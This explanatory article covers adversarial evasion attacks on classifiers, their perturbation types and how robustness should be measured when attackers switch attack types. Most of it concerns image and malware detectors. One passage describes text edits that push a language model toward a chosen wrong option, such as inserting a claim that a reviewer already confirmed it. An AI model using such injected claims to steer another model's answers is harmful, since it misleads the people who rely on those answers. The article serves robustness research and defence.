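# Evasion attackers who can choose their attack type, and how much of the threat a classifier's defences cover

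## What is an evasion attack, and what kinds can an attacker choose from?

A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. An evasion attack alters an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier gives the wrong answer. For example, a spammer might reword a message until a spam filter lets it through, or a malware author might change a program until a malware detector classifies it as harmless. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates demonstrations against simple spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective general method that also worked on neural networks, the family of models behind most modern image recognition.

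Evasion happens outside the laboratory too. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020. People used masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of somebody else. This variety matters because designers build most defences against one kind of alteration.

Evasion differs from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself before the classifier goes into use. For example, a poisoner might add mislabelled emails to a spam filter's training data, while an evader leaves the filter alone and changes only the message. A backdoor attack combines poisoning and evasion. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input, so they need control of both.

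### From scores to a label

A classifier computes a score for each class and reports the class with the highest one. If $f_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$ on input $x$, the label is $\arg\max_k f_k(x)$, meaning the $k$ with the largest score. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The attacker doesn't need the cat score to collapse; it is enough that some other score ends up higher. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, track progress with the margin

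$$f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x),$$

where $y$ is the correct class. The margin here is 0.3, and the attack has succeeded once it drops below zero. An attacker who insists on one particular wrong label, say fox, is making a targeted attack, which is usually harder.

A program or email must be turned into a list of numbers before a classifier can compute its scores. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call this step a feature mapping in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. It hardly matters for images, which are already lists of numbers, but for programs it causes the attacker a good deal of trouble, as described below.

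### The main attack types

The alteration must be limited, because if an attacker could swap the cat photograph for one of a dog, the classifier would be right to answer "dog". A perturbation set usually defines this limit. It contains all the alterations of one type and size that the attacker may make to a given input. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, describe each attack type by such a set, written $S$.

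Faint noise is the type that researchers have studied most. The attacker adds a small amount $\delta_i$ to each number in the image, and a norm condenses all those changes into one figure for their size. Three norms are common:

- $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, the largest single change (the l-infinity norm)
- $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, the ordinary straight-line distance (the l2 norm)
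- $\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|$, the sum of the sizes of all the changes (the l1 norm)

For the change $\delta = (0.03, -0.04, 0)$, the l-infinity norm is 0.04, the l2 norm is $\sqrt{0.0009 + 0.0016} = 0.05$, and the l1 norm is 0.07. The changes whose norm is at most some limit $\varepsilon$ form a "ball" around the original image, and the norm determines the ball's shape.

The shape matters more in a real image than in a three-number example. Tramèr and Boneh experimented on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture is 32 pixels square, which makes 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. Their l-infinity limit of 4/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to about 0.016. Changing them all by that much gives an l1 norm of roughly 48, about six times their l1 limit of 2000/255, or about 7.8. An attacker under the l1 limit could change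 seven values across the whole range, which the l-infinity limit forbids. Two attacks can therefore be of different types even if both only add noise.

Rotations and shifts work differently. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the attacker turn a picture by up to 30 degrees and slide it by about 10% of its width or height, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. If the centre of the picture is $(0,0)$, the pixel at $(u,v)$ moves to

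$$(u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u,\;\; u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v).$$

The angle $\theta$ and the shifts $\delta u$ and $\delta v$ completely determine the alteration. A person sees the same object slightly tilted, but the pixel-by-pixel change can be very large because every sharp edge has moved.

An attacker can also change a picture's colours. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, shifted the hue of every pixel by one amount and the saturation (colourfulness) by another, and left the brightness alone. A green frog might turn purple but keep its shape. They tried up to 1,000 random shifts per picture, which cut the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network from 93.6% to 5.7%. For more than 14% of the pictures, the first shift was enough to cause a misclassification.

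All of these alterations keep the picture looking whole, whereas a visible patch replaces one region with whatever the attacker likes. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, printed a sticker and laid it on a table beside a banana. The classifier's top label changed from "banana", with 97% confidence, to "toaster", with 99%. They had optimised the patch over many images, positions and angles, so an attacker can print and use it without knowing anything about the scene. They dropped the requirement that the change be subtle because many classifiers run with nobody checking each input.

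Changes to a program face a stricter condition, since the altered program must still run and do what it did before. Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on such attacks. The attacker has only certain transformations available, the program must keep its function, it must look plausible to a human analyst, and the change must survive routine clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs. There is also no general way to turn a list of features back into a program. An attacker may work out which feature values would fool the detector and then find that no working program has them, or that changing one feature also changes others. Pierazzi and colleagues still managed to automatically produce thousands of altered Android apps that evaded a leading detector of the time and its hardened version.

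*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested defences against nine attack types, including elastic distortions and alterations that exploit JPEG compression. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) adds edits made through an image generator, where the attacker adjusts the generator's internal settings to produce a plausible new picture instead of adding noise to an existing one. Dai and colleagues observe that most research still concerns defences against l2 or l-infinity noise.

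### Attack type and attack algorithm

A perturbation set only fixes what the attacker may do. Finding a successful alteration inside it takes a search procedure, the attack algorithm, and it is easy to confuse the two. The standard algorithm for noise is projected gradient descent. In the version for the l-infinity norm, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual yardstick, each step is

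$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $x$ is the original input and $x^t$ the altered one after $t$ steps. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier, with learned parameters $\theta$, does worse on the correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the slope of the loss for each input value, that is, whether raising the value would raise or lower the loss and how steeply. Only the direction matters for this version, so $\mathrm{sign}$ reduces each slope to plus or minus one, and $\alpha$ sets how far to move. Finally $\Pi_{x+S}$, the projection, pulls the result back to the nearest point that the perturbation set allows. (The procedure climbs the loss, despite its name.)

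For example, suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, the limit on its total change is 0.03, and each step is 0.01. If the slope stays positive, three steps raise the value to 0.53. A fourth would raise it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. Attackers usually begin from a random point within the limit and repeat the whole run from several starting points.

For the l2 norm, the step follows the gradient, scaled to length one. For the l1 norm, the steepest step changes only the value with the largest slope. Tramèr and Boneh found this so slow that they designed a variant that changes many values at once.

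The Square Attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues uses no gradients. It changes the colour of a randomly placed square, queries the classifier for its scores, and keeps the change only if the margin has shrunk. It repeats this for up to about 10,000 rounds. The search method is very different from projected gradient descent, but it can explore the same l-infinity ball, so a defender who tests with both is testing only one attack type, though more thoroughly. Adding the Square Attack is still useful because a search without gradients can expose gradient masking, where a defence hides the gradients without removing the alterations that fool the classifier.

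A rotation, by contrast, generally lies outside the noise ball altogether, and no amount of searching inside the ball will turn it up. It also calls for a different search. Engstrom and colleagues ran three algorithms over the same set of rotations and shifts, against the same ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which got 92.62% of unaltered pictures right:

| Search over rotations and shifts | Accuracy left |
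|---|---|
| Gradient steps (200) | 62.69% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 20.13% |
| Grid of 775 combinations | 2.80% |

Ten random guesses did far more damage than 200 gradient steps, because the loss, plotted against angle and shift, has many low peaks where a climbing procedure gets stuck. This is less of a problem with noise. Mądry and colleagues started projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly. The table also shows that robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack, depends on the search algorithm as well as the attack type, so reported figures based on a weak search make a classifier look stronger than it is.

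### What the attacker knows

NIST distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only submit inputs and see the outputs. If the outputs include scores, the attack is score-based. If they give only the final label, it is decision-based, which is harder. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the architecture but not the parameters. Attackers without white-box access can also train a substitute classifier, attack that, and try the resulting inputs on the real target, which often works.

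An attacker's access to the classifier is separate from the type of attack, though experiments tend to vary both together. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested two attackers against one undefended malware detector. The white-box attacker ran projected gradient descent on the detector's numerical features and succeeded 100% of the time. The black-box attacker, who altered actual programs and saw only the detector's score, succeeded about 13% of the time. Part of this gap may come from the attack type rather than the access, because the white-box attacker never had to produce a program that runs. Limited access is also not always much of a handicap, since the ten random rotations above needed only the network's answers.

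### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over models of a maximum over alterations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed alteration $\delta$ that most raises the loss on a given input. The defender then chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimise this worst-case loss, averaged over inputs and labels ($\mathbb{E}$). In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For each batch, projected gradient descent alters the examples, and an ordinary training step then adjusts the parameters to classify the altered versions correctly.

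In 2017 Mądry and colleagues used this method to train a CIFAR-10 network that was 46% accurate under their strongest noise attack, a large advance at the time. The method has drawbacks, including lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, but Xie and colleagues still describe it as the standard defence against a single known threat.

If the loss is small for every alteration in $S$, no attack within $S$ can succeed. This is a strong property, though approximate in practice because projected gradient descent only estimates the maximum. The weak point is that the formula does not constrain the loss for alterations outside $S$. If a designer includes only faint noise in $S$, any resistance the classifier has to rotation is incidental.

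Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against l-infinity noise, and it classified 80.21% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 20.98% when an attacker could pick the worst rotation of up to 30 degrees, slightly less than the 24.71% that a network with no adversarial training scored against the same attack. When the attacker could also shift the picture, accuracy fell to 6.02%. Tramèr and Boneh later trained a network of the same kind that kept 71.0% accuracy under noise. When the attacker could choose between noise and a rotation with a shift for each picture, the network's union accuracy, the share of pictures it classified correctly under both attacks, was 8.7%.

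## How is an attacker who can choose among attack types modelled?

How much damage an attacker can do with several attack types depends on how freely they can switch between them. A spammer who must use one template for a million messages is more limited than one who can rework each message until it gets through. Researchers use a different error rate for each kind of attacker, and these rates can differ widely even for the same classifier and attacks.

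### Three error rates

With a single attack type, Tramèr and Boneh define the error rate of a classifier $f$ under a perturbation set $S$ as

$$R(f;S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{r \in S} \mathbf{1}[f(x+r) \neq y]\right].$$

Here $f$ outputs a label, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if that label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The maximum is 1 if at least one allowed alteration $r$ makes the label wrong, so the average over inputs is the share of inputs that the attacker can make $f$ misclassify. Robust accuracy is one minus this share.

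For $n$ attack types with sets $S_1, \dots, S_n$, they give two error rates:

$$R_{\text{union}}(f) = R(f;\, S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n), \qquad R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(f;S_i).$$

Union accuracy is the classifier's accuracy against an attacker who picks the most damaging alteration of any type for each input. Average robust accuracy is the mean of the classifier's accuracies against each attack type, tested separately. Subtracting either accuracy from one gives the corresponding error rate.

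Between the two is an attacker who may choose any type but must then use it on every input. In MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues give this attacker's error rate as

$$R_{\text{one}}(f) = \max_i R(f;S_i).$$

They label it "multi-max", which is easy to confuse with Tramèr and Boneh's notation, where "max" marks the union error.

Suppose a classifier gets ten inputs right before any attack. Attack A fools it on inputs 1 to 3, and attack B on inputs 3 to 5.

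| What the attacker does | Inputs misclassified | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Uses A on every input | 1, 2, 3 | 70% |
| Uses B on every input | 3, 4, 5 | 70% |
| Uses whichever works on each input | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |

The average robust accuracy and the accuracy against an attacker who must use the same attack on every input are both 70%. An attacker who can choose an attack for each input lowers accuracy by another 20 points, to 50%. The drop would have been 30 points if the two attacks had not both succeeded on input 3.

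If we add an attack C that never works, the average rises to 80%, although the classifier is no safer than before. The union accuracy stays at 50%, because a new attack can lower it or leave it unchanged but can't raise it. Anyone reporting an average can therefore improve the figure by testing against more weak attacks.

### How far the union can fall

The separate accuracies don't determine the union accuracy, since that also depends on how much the errors overlap. They do put limits on it. Let $e_i$ be the share of inputs misclassified under attack type $i$. The inputs misclassified under at least one type are at least as many as those under the most damaging type, and at most as many as all the types' errors added together. So

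$$1 - \sum_i e_i \;\le\; \text{union accuracy} \;\le\; \min_i\,(1 - e_i),$$

and of course the union accuracy can't go below zero. Take three attacks that each leave 90% accuracy. If all three work on the same tenth of the inputs, the union accuracy is 90%. If they work on three separate tenths, it is 70%.

The lower limit is a little pessimistic for a classifier that also makes mistakes on unaltered inputs. The attacker can leave an input alone, so those mistakes count as errors under every attack, and the sum counts them once per attack. If the classifier gets 4% of unaltered inputs wrong, each attack in the example adds only 6 percentage points of further errors. The union error is then at most $4 + 3 \times 6 = 22\%$, and the union accuracy is at least 78%.

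With many attacks, the limits on the attacker's success are so far apart that they give almost no information. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, describes the extreme case of $n$ inputs and $n$ attacks, where attack $i$ works only on input $i$. With a hundred of each, every attack on its own leaves 99% accuracy, yet an attacker who chooses an attack for each input gets them all misclassified. Goodfellow's remedy is "attack bundling", which runs all the attacks on each input, keeps the attacker's best result, and only then computes the error rate.

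Combining several attack algorithms of one type gives a better estimate of robust accuracy against that type, and combining algorithms across types gives an estimate of union accuracy. Both estimates are still too high if the algorithms are poor at finding adversarial examples.

In practice, different attack types can fool a classifier on many of the same inputs. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on both noise and rotations with shifts, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 89.6% under noise and 85.6% under rotations with shifts, so its union accuracy had to be between 75.2% and 85.6%. They measured 83.8%, which means that an attacker who already had rotations and shifts gained only 1.8 points by adding noise. Their other networks trained on several attack types showed a similar pattern, classifying most inputs correctly under either every type or none.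 They suggest that some inputs are easier to classify robustly. These results are encouraging for defenders, but the networks had trained on all the attacks used to test them.

### What the defender knows in advance

Dai and colleagues turn this last condition into part of a formal game. It begins with two sets of attacks: $K$, the attacks that can occur in use, and $K_{\text{learner}}$, the attacks that the defender may use while building the classifier. The defender then chooses a training method and produces a classifier $h$. Finally, each attack in $K$ searches for the alteration that most raises the loss of the finished $h$. The defender wins if

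$$\frac{\text{err}(h;K)}{\min_{h^*} \text{err}(h^*;K)} \le \gamma,$$

where the denominator is the lowest error that any classifier of the same kind could achieve and $\gamma$ is a tolerance fixed beforehand. For example, if the best possible classifier would still have 20% error and $\gamma$ is 1.5, the defender wins with an error of 30% or less. This comparison avoids blaming a defence for attacks that no classifier could resist.

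The relation between the two sets gives three settings. A defender has full knowledge if $K$ and $K_{\text{learner}}$ are the same, for example when a model is trained and tested against the same three kinds of noise. The defender has partial knowledge if the sets overlap but differ, and no knowledge if they have nothing in common, for example when the defender prepared for imperceptible changes and the attacker uses a visible patch. Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic setting for images, because attackers can still use today's attacks after new ones are invented. None of the 16 defended models in their benchmark had been trained on all the attacks used to test it.

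*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gives an earlier, narrower definition. It calls an attacker "foreseen" if their perturbation set lies inside the one the defender trained on, and "unforeseen" if it strictly contains that set. The error against a foreseen attacker is guaranteed not to exceed the error on the full perturbation set used in training. Against an unforeseen attacker, the error is at least that high, and the definition doesn't limit how much higher it can be. Neither term covers an attacker who uses only rotations against a defender who trained on noise, although most people would call that attack unforeseen too. The later game covers this case as "no knowledge".

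### Ranking attackers by what they know

The attacker's knowledge varies as well, and the labels "black-box" and "white-box" describe only the two ends. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, describe what an attacker knows about a malware detector with five numbers:

- $a_1$, the share of the training data that the attacker knows
- $a_2$, whether the attacker knows the defence technique (0 or 1)
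- $a_3$, the share of the detector's features that the attacker knows
- $a_4$, how much the attacker knows about the learning algorithm and its parameters, from 0 to 1
- $a_5$, whether the attacker can query the detector without limit (0 or 1)

A pure black-box attacker is $(0,0,0,0,0)$ and a white-box attacker is $(1,1,1,1,1)$. One attacker ranks above another if none of their numbers is lower and at least one is higher. This is a partial order, meaning that some pairs are unranked. For example, an attacker who knows every feature but has few queries, $(0,0,1,0,0)$, is neither above nor below one who knows nothing but can make unlimited queries, $(0,0,0,0,1)$. Testing a defence against one of them doesn't show that it will hold against the other.

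The survey ranks defenders in the same way with four more numbers. The most relevant is $a_6$, the share of the attacker's possible manipulations that the defender knows. This share doesn't reflect how effective each manipulation is, so a defender who knows three quarters of them scores 0.75 even if the missing quarter contains the one that always works. Li and colleagues conclude from the malware literature that effective defences often require the defender to know the manipulation set, and that adversarial training is only as good as the defender's ability to identify the most powerful attack.

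Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, build similar orders for attacks on image classifiers, with separate rankings for knowledge of the model, the data, the training process and the defence. Access to scores ranks above access to labels alone. The description of an attacker includes the number of queries they have left, so they become weaker as they use them up. Fenaux and Kerschbaum surveyed published attacks and found that attackers with no information about the target model could largely compensate with knowledge of the training data or the training process. Those attackers would have ranked too low on a single scale from black-box to white-box.

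### Who moves first

The order of moves can matter more than anything else in the model. Consider Tramèr and Boneh's noise-trained CIFAR-10 network, described earlier, and another that they trained only against rotations with shifts. Their published averages imply roughly these accuracies:

| Network | Under noise | Under rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against noise | 71% | 9% |
| Trained against rotation and shift | 0% | 83% |

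Suppose these are the only two networks available. If the attacker has to commit to an attack type first, the defender picks the matching network, and the attacker's best choice is noise, which leaves 71% accuracy. If the defender has to commit first, the attacker picks the type that the network can't handle. The defender's best choice is then the noise-trained network, with 9%. In general,

$$\max_i \min_f R(f;S_i) \;\le\; \min_f \max_i R(f;S_i).$$

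The left side is the error when the attacker moves first, and the right side is the error when the defender moves first, so moving second never hurts either player. Here the error is 62 points higher when the attacker moves second.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains why a defender who moves second has such an advantage. An attack that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. This stops working once the attack depends on the model, because the distribution changes whenever the defender retrains. Researchers published several methods for detecting attacked inputs, and Carlini and Wagner then broke many of them. Gilmer and colleagues think confusion about who moves first led to this wasted effort, and that a clear statement of the order might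 have prevented it.

In practice, attacker and defender usually take turns. A spam filter's operator retrains on last month's spam, and the spammers adjust to the new filter. Gilmer and colleagues point to an older distinction between reactive defences, which adapt to attacks already seen, and proactive defences, which must anticipate new ones. A reactive defender's advantage lasts only until the attacker adapts, so the speed of retraining matters as well as the quality of the classifier.

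### Tries, feedback and costs

The union accuracy assumes that the attacker can try every attack on every input and keep whatever works. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) tests an attacker with fewer tries. The target was Laya, an open model that reads a text and a list of named options and gives each option a probability. The attacker had 34 edits meant to give a particular wrong option the highest probability, such as adding a claim that a reviewer had already confirmed that option. No defence was designed or trained using these edits. For each text, the attacker tried some number of randomly chosen edits, saw the resulting probabilities, and kept the best edit.

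| Version of Laya | 1 edit | 5 edits | 10 edits | All 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no added defence | 23.2% | 53.9% | 65.3% | 87.0% |
| With a filter that cleans the text | 18.1% | 48.6% | 60.1% | 84.2% |
| With aliases for the option names | 20.8% | 50.4% | 64.9% | 92.9% |
| Adversarially trained on other edits | 5.3% | 15.0% | 26.2% | 57.9% |

The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender. The first column corresponds to an average over attacks and the last to the union. The filter cuts the success rate by about a fifth when the attacker has one edit, but makes almost no difference when the attacker has all 34. Aliases lower the success rate slightly for a single edit but raise it for an attacker with all 34, so a defender who relied on the average would wrongly favour them against a persistent attacker. Adversarial training keeps its advantage throughout,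 though the success rate against it rises from about one in twenty to more than one in two.

How quickly success grows with more tries also shows how much the attacks overlap. If each edit worked independently with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ tries would succeed with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. For the undefended model, with $p = 0.232$, this gives 73% after five tries and 93% after ten. The measured values are lower, at 53.9% and 65.3%, because most of the edits fail on some texts. Assuming independence would therefore overstate the attacker's success here, but an estimate based on a single try would miss most of it.

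To pick the best attack for each input, an attacker needs feedback or a substitute for it. Goodfellow lists circumstances in which an attacker can't do this. They may see no output from the classifier, or may not know the input in advance and have too little time to try many attacks. A service may ban accounts that appear to be experimenting. A classifier that answers partly at random may also give a different answer when the attacker resends an input that worked before. Attackers can get around some of these obstacles. One with a copy of the model can experiment in private and send only the final version, to avoid a ban. One with no access can try each version on a collection of substitute models and send the one that fools the most of them. And if failed attempts have no consequences, a spammer needs no feedback, since they can send every version and need only one to be delivered.

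*Ares* (2022), a framework for simulating contests between attackers and defenders, models some of these pressures. The attacker can use more than one attack algorithm and can lose reward if the defender detects the attack. The attacker can also learn a policy from the defender's responses, and may send queries that don't advance the attack in order to avoid detection.

Costs can make an attacker stop well before reaching the union of the attacks' successes. *Playing to Learn Better* (2020) models evasion as a repeated game in which the attacker's payoff includes the chance of fooling the classifier, the value of doing so, and a cost that depends on the strength of the alteration. In the ten-input example, suppose each success is worth 10, attack A costs 1 per input and attack B costs 6. Using A on all ten inputs earns 30 and costs 10. Trying B on the seven inputs where A failed would add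 two successes, worth 20, but cost 42. A rational attacker who can't tell in advance where B will work therefore stops after A, and accuracy stays at 70%. If a new tool cuts B's cost to 2, trying B on those seven inputs costs 14, which is less than the 20 it earns, so the attacker continues and accuracy falls to 50% even though the classifier hasn't changed.

The error rates above count any wrong label as a success for the attacker, but *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out that the attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss. An intruder at a secure building gains nothing if a face recogniser mistakes them for another stranger, because they need to be mistaken for someone with access. For such an attacker, the union accuracy overstates the danger unless the tester counts only the mistakes that would let the intruder in.

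### When to use the average and when the union

The average is the right measure when the mix of attacks is known and won't change in response to the defence. Dai and colleagues write it as an expected error, with each attack weighted by how often it occurs. Suppose a filter is 90% accurate against an old tool that accounts for 80% of attacks, and 40% accurate against a newer tool that accounts for the other 20%. The expected accuracy is $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 80\%$. The plain average, 65%, would be correct only if both tools were equally common. If the attackers notice that the newer tool works better and all switch to it, accuracy falls to 40%, the value for an attacker who uses the single most effective type on everything.

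When an attacker can choose the attack type for each input, union accuracy is the appropriate measure, and average accuracy can rank defences in the wrong order. Of the two specialised CIFAR-10 networks above, the one trained on rotations and shifts has the higher average, 41.3% against 40.0%. But its union accuracy is zero, because noise alone defeats it on every picture, while the noise-trained network's is 8.7%. Both are weak defences, which is not apparent from averages of around 40%. Tramèr and Boneh use the average to study trade-offs between attack types and regard the union as the more natural measure for security.

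One very hard attack can dominate the union. If the list includes an attack against which even the best ten-class classifier can only guess, no defence can score much above 10%, and the union hides how defences differ on the other attacks. Dai and colleagues therefore compare the accuracy against each attack with the best attainable accuracy against it. Reporting the separate accuracies beside the union also helps, because they show the defender which attack is lowering the score. The tester still has to decide which attacks to list, and the union does not cover an attacker who applies two of them to the same input.

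## How much protection is lost when the attacker changes attack type, and why?

A defence built against one attack type often gives little or no protection against another. How much protection is lost depends on the two types and on how strong each attack is. Some networks also resist other attack types much better than others do, even when they score nearly the same on the attack they were trained against.

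### A malware detector under two attacks

Li and colleagues, whose undefended Windows malware detector appeared earlier, also tested eight defended versions of it. The detector turns each program into an image and classifies the image with a network pretrained on photographs. Because malware changes quickly, the researchers retrained the detector each month on older labelled programs plus 500 recent ones, then tested it on the following month's malware. They did this for five pairs of months in the second half of 2024.

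They used the two attacks described earlier. One adds l-infinity noise to the image, and the other, MalGuise, changes the program itself. MalGuise redirects a function call to a new section at the end of the file. That section contains instructions that do nothing, the original call, and a jump back to where the program left off, so the program behaves as before. The attack searches for the combination of redirected calls that makes the program look most harmless to the classifier.

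Six of the defended versions were trained on noise, and two on programs that MalGuise had altered. The table compares four of them with the undefended detector. The figures are averages over the five months and three settings of the detector's alarm threshold.

| Detector | Success rate of noise up to 8/255 | Success rate of MalGuise | Malware caught without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
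| Trained on noise up to 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Trained on noise up to 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Trained on altered recent malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Trained on altered recent and older malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training on altered programs more than halved MalGuise's success rate, but noise attacks still evaded the detector every time. Training on noise did not clearly help against MalGuise either. MalGuise succeeded between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time against the six noise-trained versions, compared with 12.9% against the undefended detector. The undefended rate had a standard deviation of almost 9 percentage points across the months, so differences of two or three points mean little.

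Protection could fail even when the attacker only made the same attack stronger. The detector in the second row had trained on noise of up to 2/255, so noise of that size evaded it only 3.2% of the time, but noise four times as strong evaded it 75.9% of the time.

Li and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to how the changes are distributed across the image. Noise alters every pixel slightly, while MalGuise alters a few places in the program and therefore a few regions of the image. A network can become robust to one kind of change without becoming robust to the other.

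The noise attack never had to produce a program that runs, so the 100% figures show a weakness in the network but don't measure how much real malware would get through. In the other direction, training on noise did not reliably stop MalGuise. That result doesn't have the same limitation, because MalGuise is designed to produce working programs.

The best choice of defence depends on whether the noise attack is realistic. If attackers can use both attacks, the detector trained on 8/255 noise is by far the safest in the table. They would evade it at most $12.1 + 10.2 = 22.3\%$ of the time, compared with 100% for either detector trained on altered programs. If attackers can only submit working programs, the detector trained on altered recent malware is better. MalGuise evades it half as often as the noise-trained detector, and it catches more malware when there is no attack (70.0% compared with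 57.5%). A defender can therefore choose the wrong defence by considering an unrealistic attack type as well as by overlooking a realistic one.

MalGuise was also unusually weak against this detector. The same attack succeeded over 90% of the time when Li and colleagues ran it on MalConv, a detector that reads a program's raw bytes. They suggest that a network pretrained on photographs tends to ignore small local changes. They also attacked only malware that all nine detectors caught without an attack, which is the easiest malware to detect, so success rates on ordinary malware might be higher.

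### Results on images

Researchers had found similar failures on images by 2019. The accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's noise-trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 71.0% to 8.7% when the attacker could also use rotations and shifts, and to 16.4% when the extra option was l1 noise instead. On MNIST's handwritten digits, a noise-trained network's accuracy fell from about 91% to 6.8% when the attacker could also use l1 and l2 noise, and to 0.2% with rotations and shifts.

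Protection can transfer much better in one direction than the other. A CIFAR-10 network trained only on l1 noise kept 66.2% accuracy under l1 noise and 53.4% under l-infinity noise. Its union accuracy was 53.1%, over three times that of the network trained on l-infinity noise. But on MNIST, the l1-trained network had 0% accuracy under l-infinity noise. The limits on l-infinity noise may explain some of this contrast, because the MNIST attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the CIFAR-10 attacker by only 0.016.

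Newer networks are stronger, but many have the same gap. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured 30 publicly available defended networks under several kinds of noise. Twenty classify pictures from CIFAR-10 and ten classify pictures from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The table gives the robust accuracy of eight networks under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attack algorithms. The limits for l-infinity, l2 and l1 noise were 8/255, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255, 3 and 40 on ImageNet.

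| Pictures | Lead developer | Trained on | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gowal | l-infinity | 66.5% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rade | l-infinity | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rade | l2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Jiang | l1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| ImageNet | Salman | l-infinity | 29.5% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| ImageNet | Chen | l-infinity | 45.2% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
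| ImageNet | Debenedetti | l-infinity | 46.0% | 27.5% | 36.0% |
| ImageNet | Singh | l-infinity | 51.3% | 34.3% | 40.9% |

Twelve of the CIFAR-10 networks were trained on l-infinity noise. One failed completely under l-infinity, l2 and l1 noise. The other eleven kept 51–68% accuracy under l-infinity noise and 58–71% under l2 noise, but only 5–17% under l1 noise. Accuracy on the usual l-infinity test did not predict l1 accuracy. Of the eleven, the network with the highest l1 accuracy, 16.5%, had the second-lowest l-infinity accuracy.

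Rade's two networks have the same architecture, but one was trained on l-infinity noise and the other on l2 noise. The l2-trained network is 13.5 points less accurate under l-infinity noise and almost 38 points more accurate under l1 noise. Against an attacker who can choose among all three kinds of noise, the l-infinity-trained network's union accuracy can't exceed 5.3%, while the l2-trained network's could be as high as 43.1%. A developer who looked only at l-infinity accuracy would still choose the l-infinity-trained network.

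The sizes of the perturbation sets help explain why l2 accuracy held up on CIFAR-10. If an attacker spreads an l2 change of 0.5 evenly over a picture's 3,072 values, each value changes by $0.5/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.009$. This is well inside the l-infinity limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, so a network trained on l-infinity noise has already been trained on many similar changes. An attacker with an l1 limit of 12 can instead move twelve values across the full scale. This change is unlike any in l-infinity training, and its l2 norm is $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$, about seven times the l2 limit.

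The ImageNet results are more mixed. Chen's and Debenedetti's networks had almost the same accuracy under l-infinity noise, but under l1 noise Debenedetti's was about four times as accurate. All ten ImageNet networks had trained only on l-infinity noise, yet five still got at least a third of their answers right under l1 noise. A network trained on one kind of noise can therefore still have some resistance to another. Something other than the training noise must explain the differences between the networks, but Scionis and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

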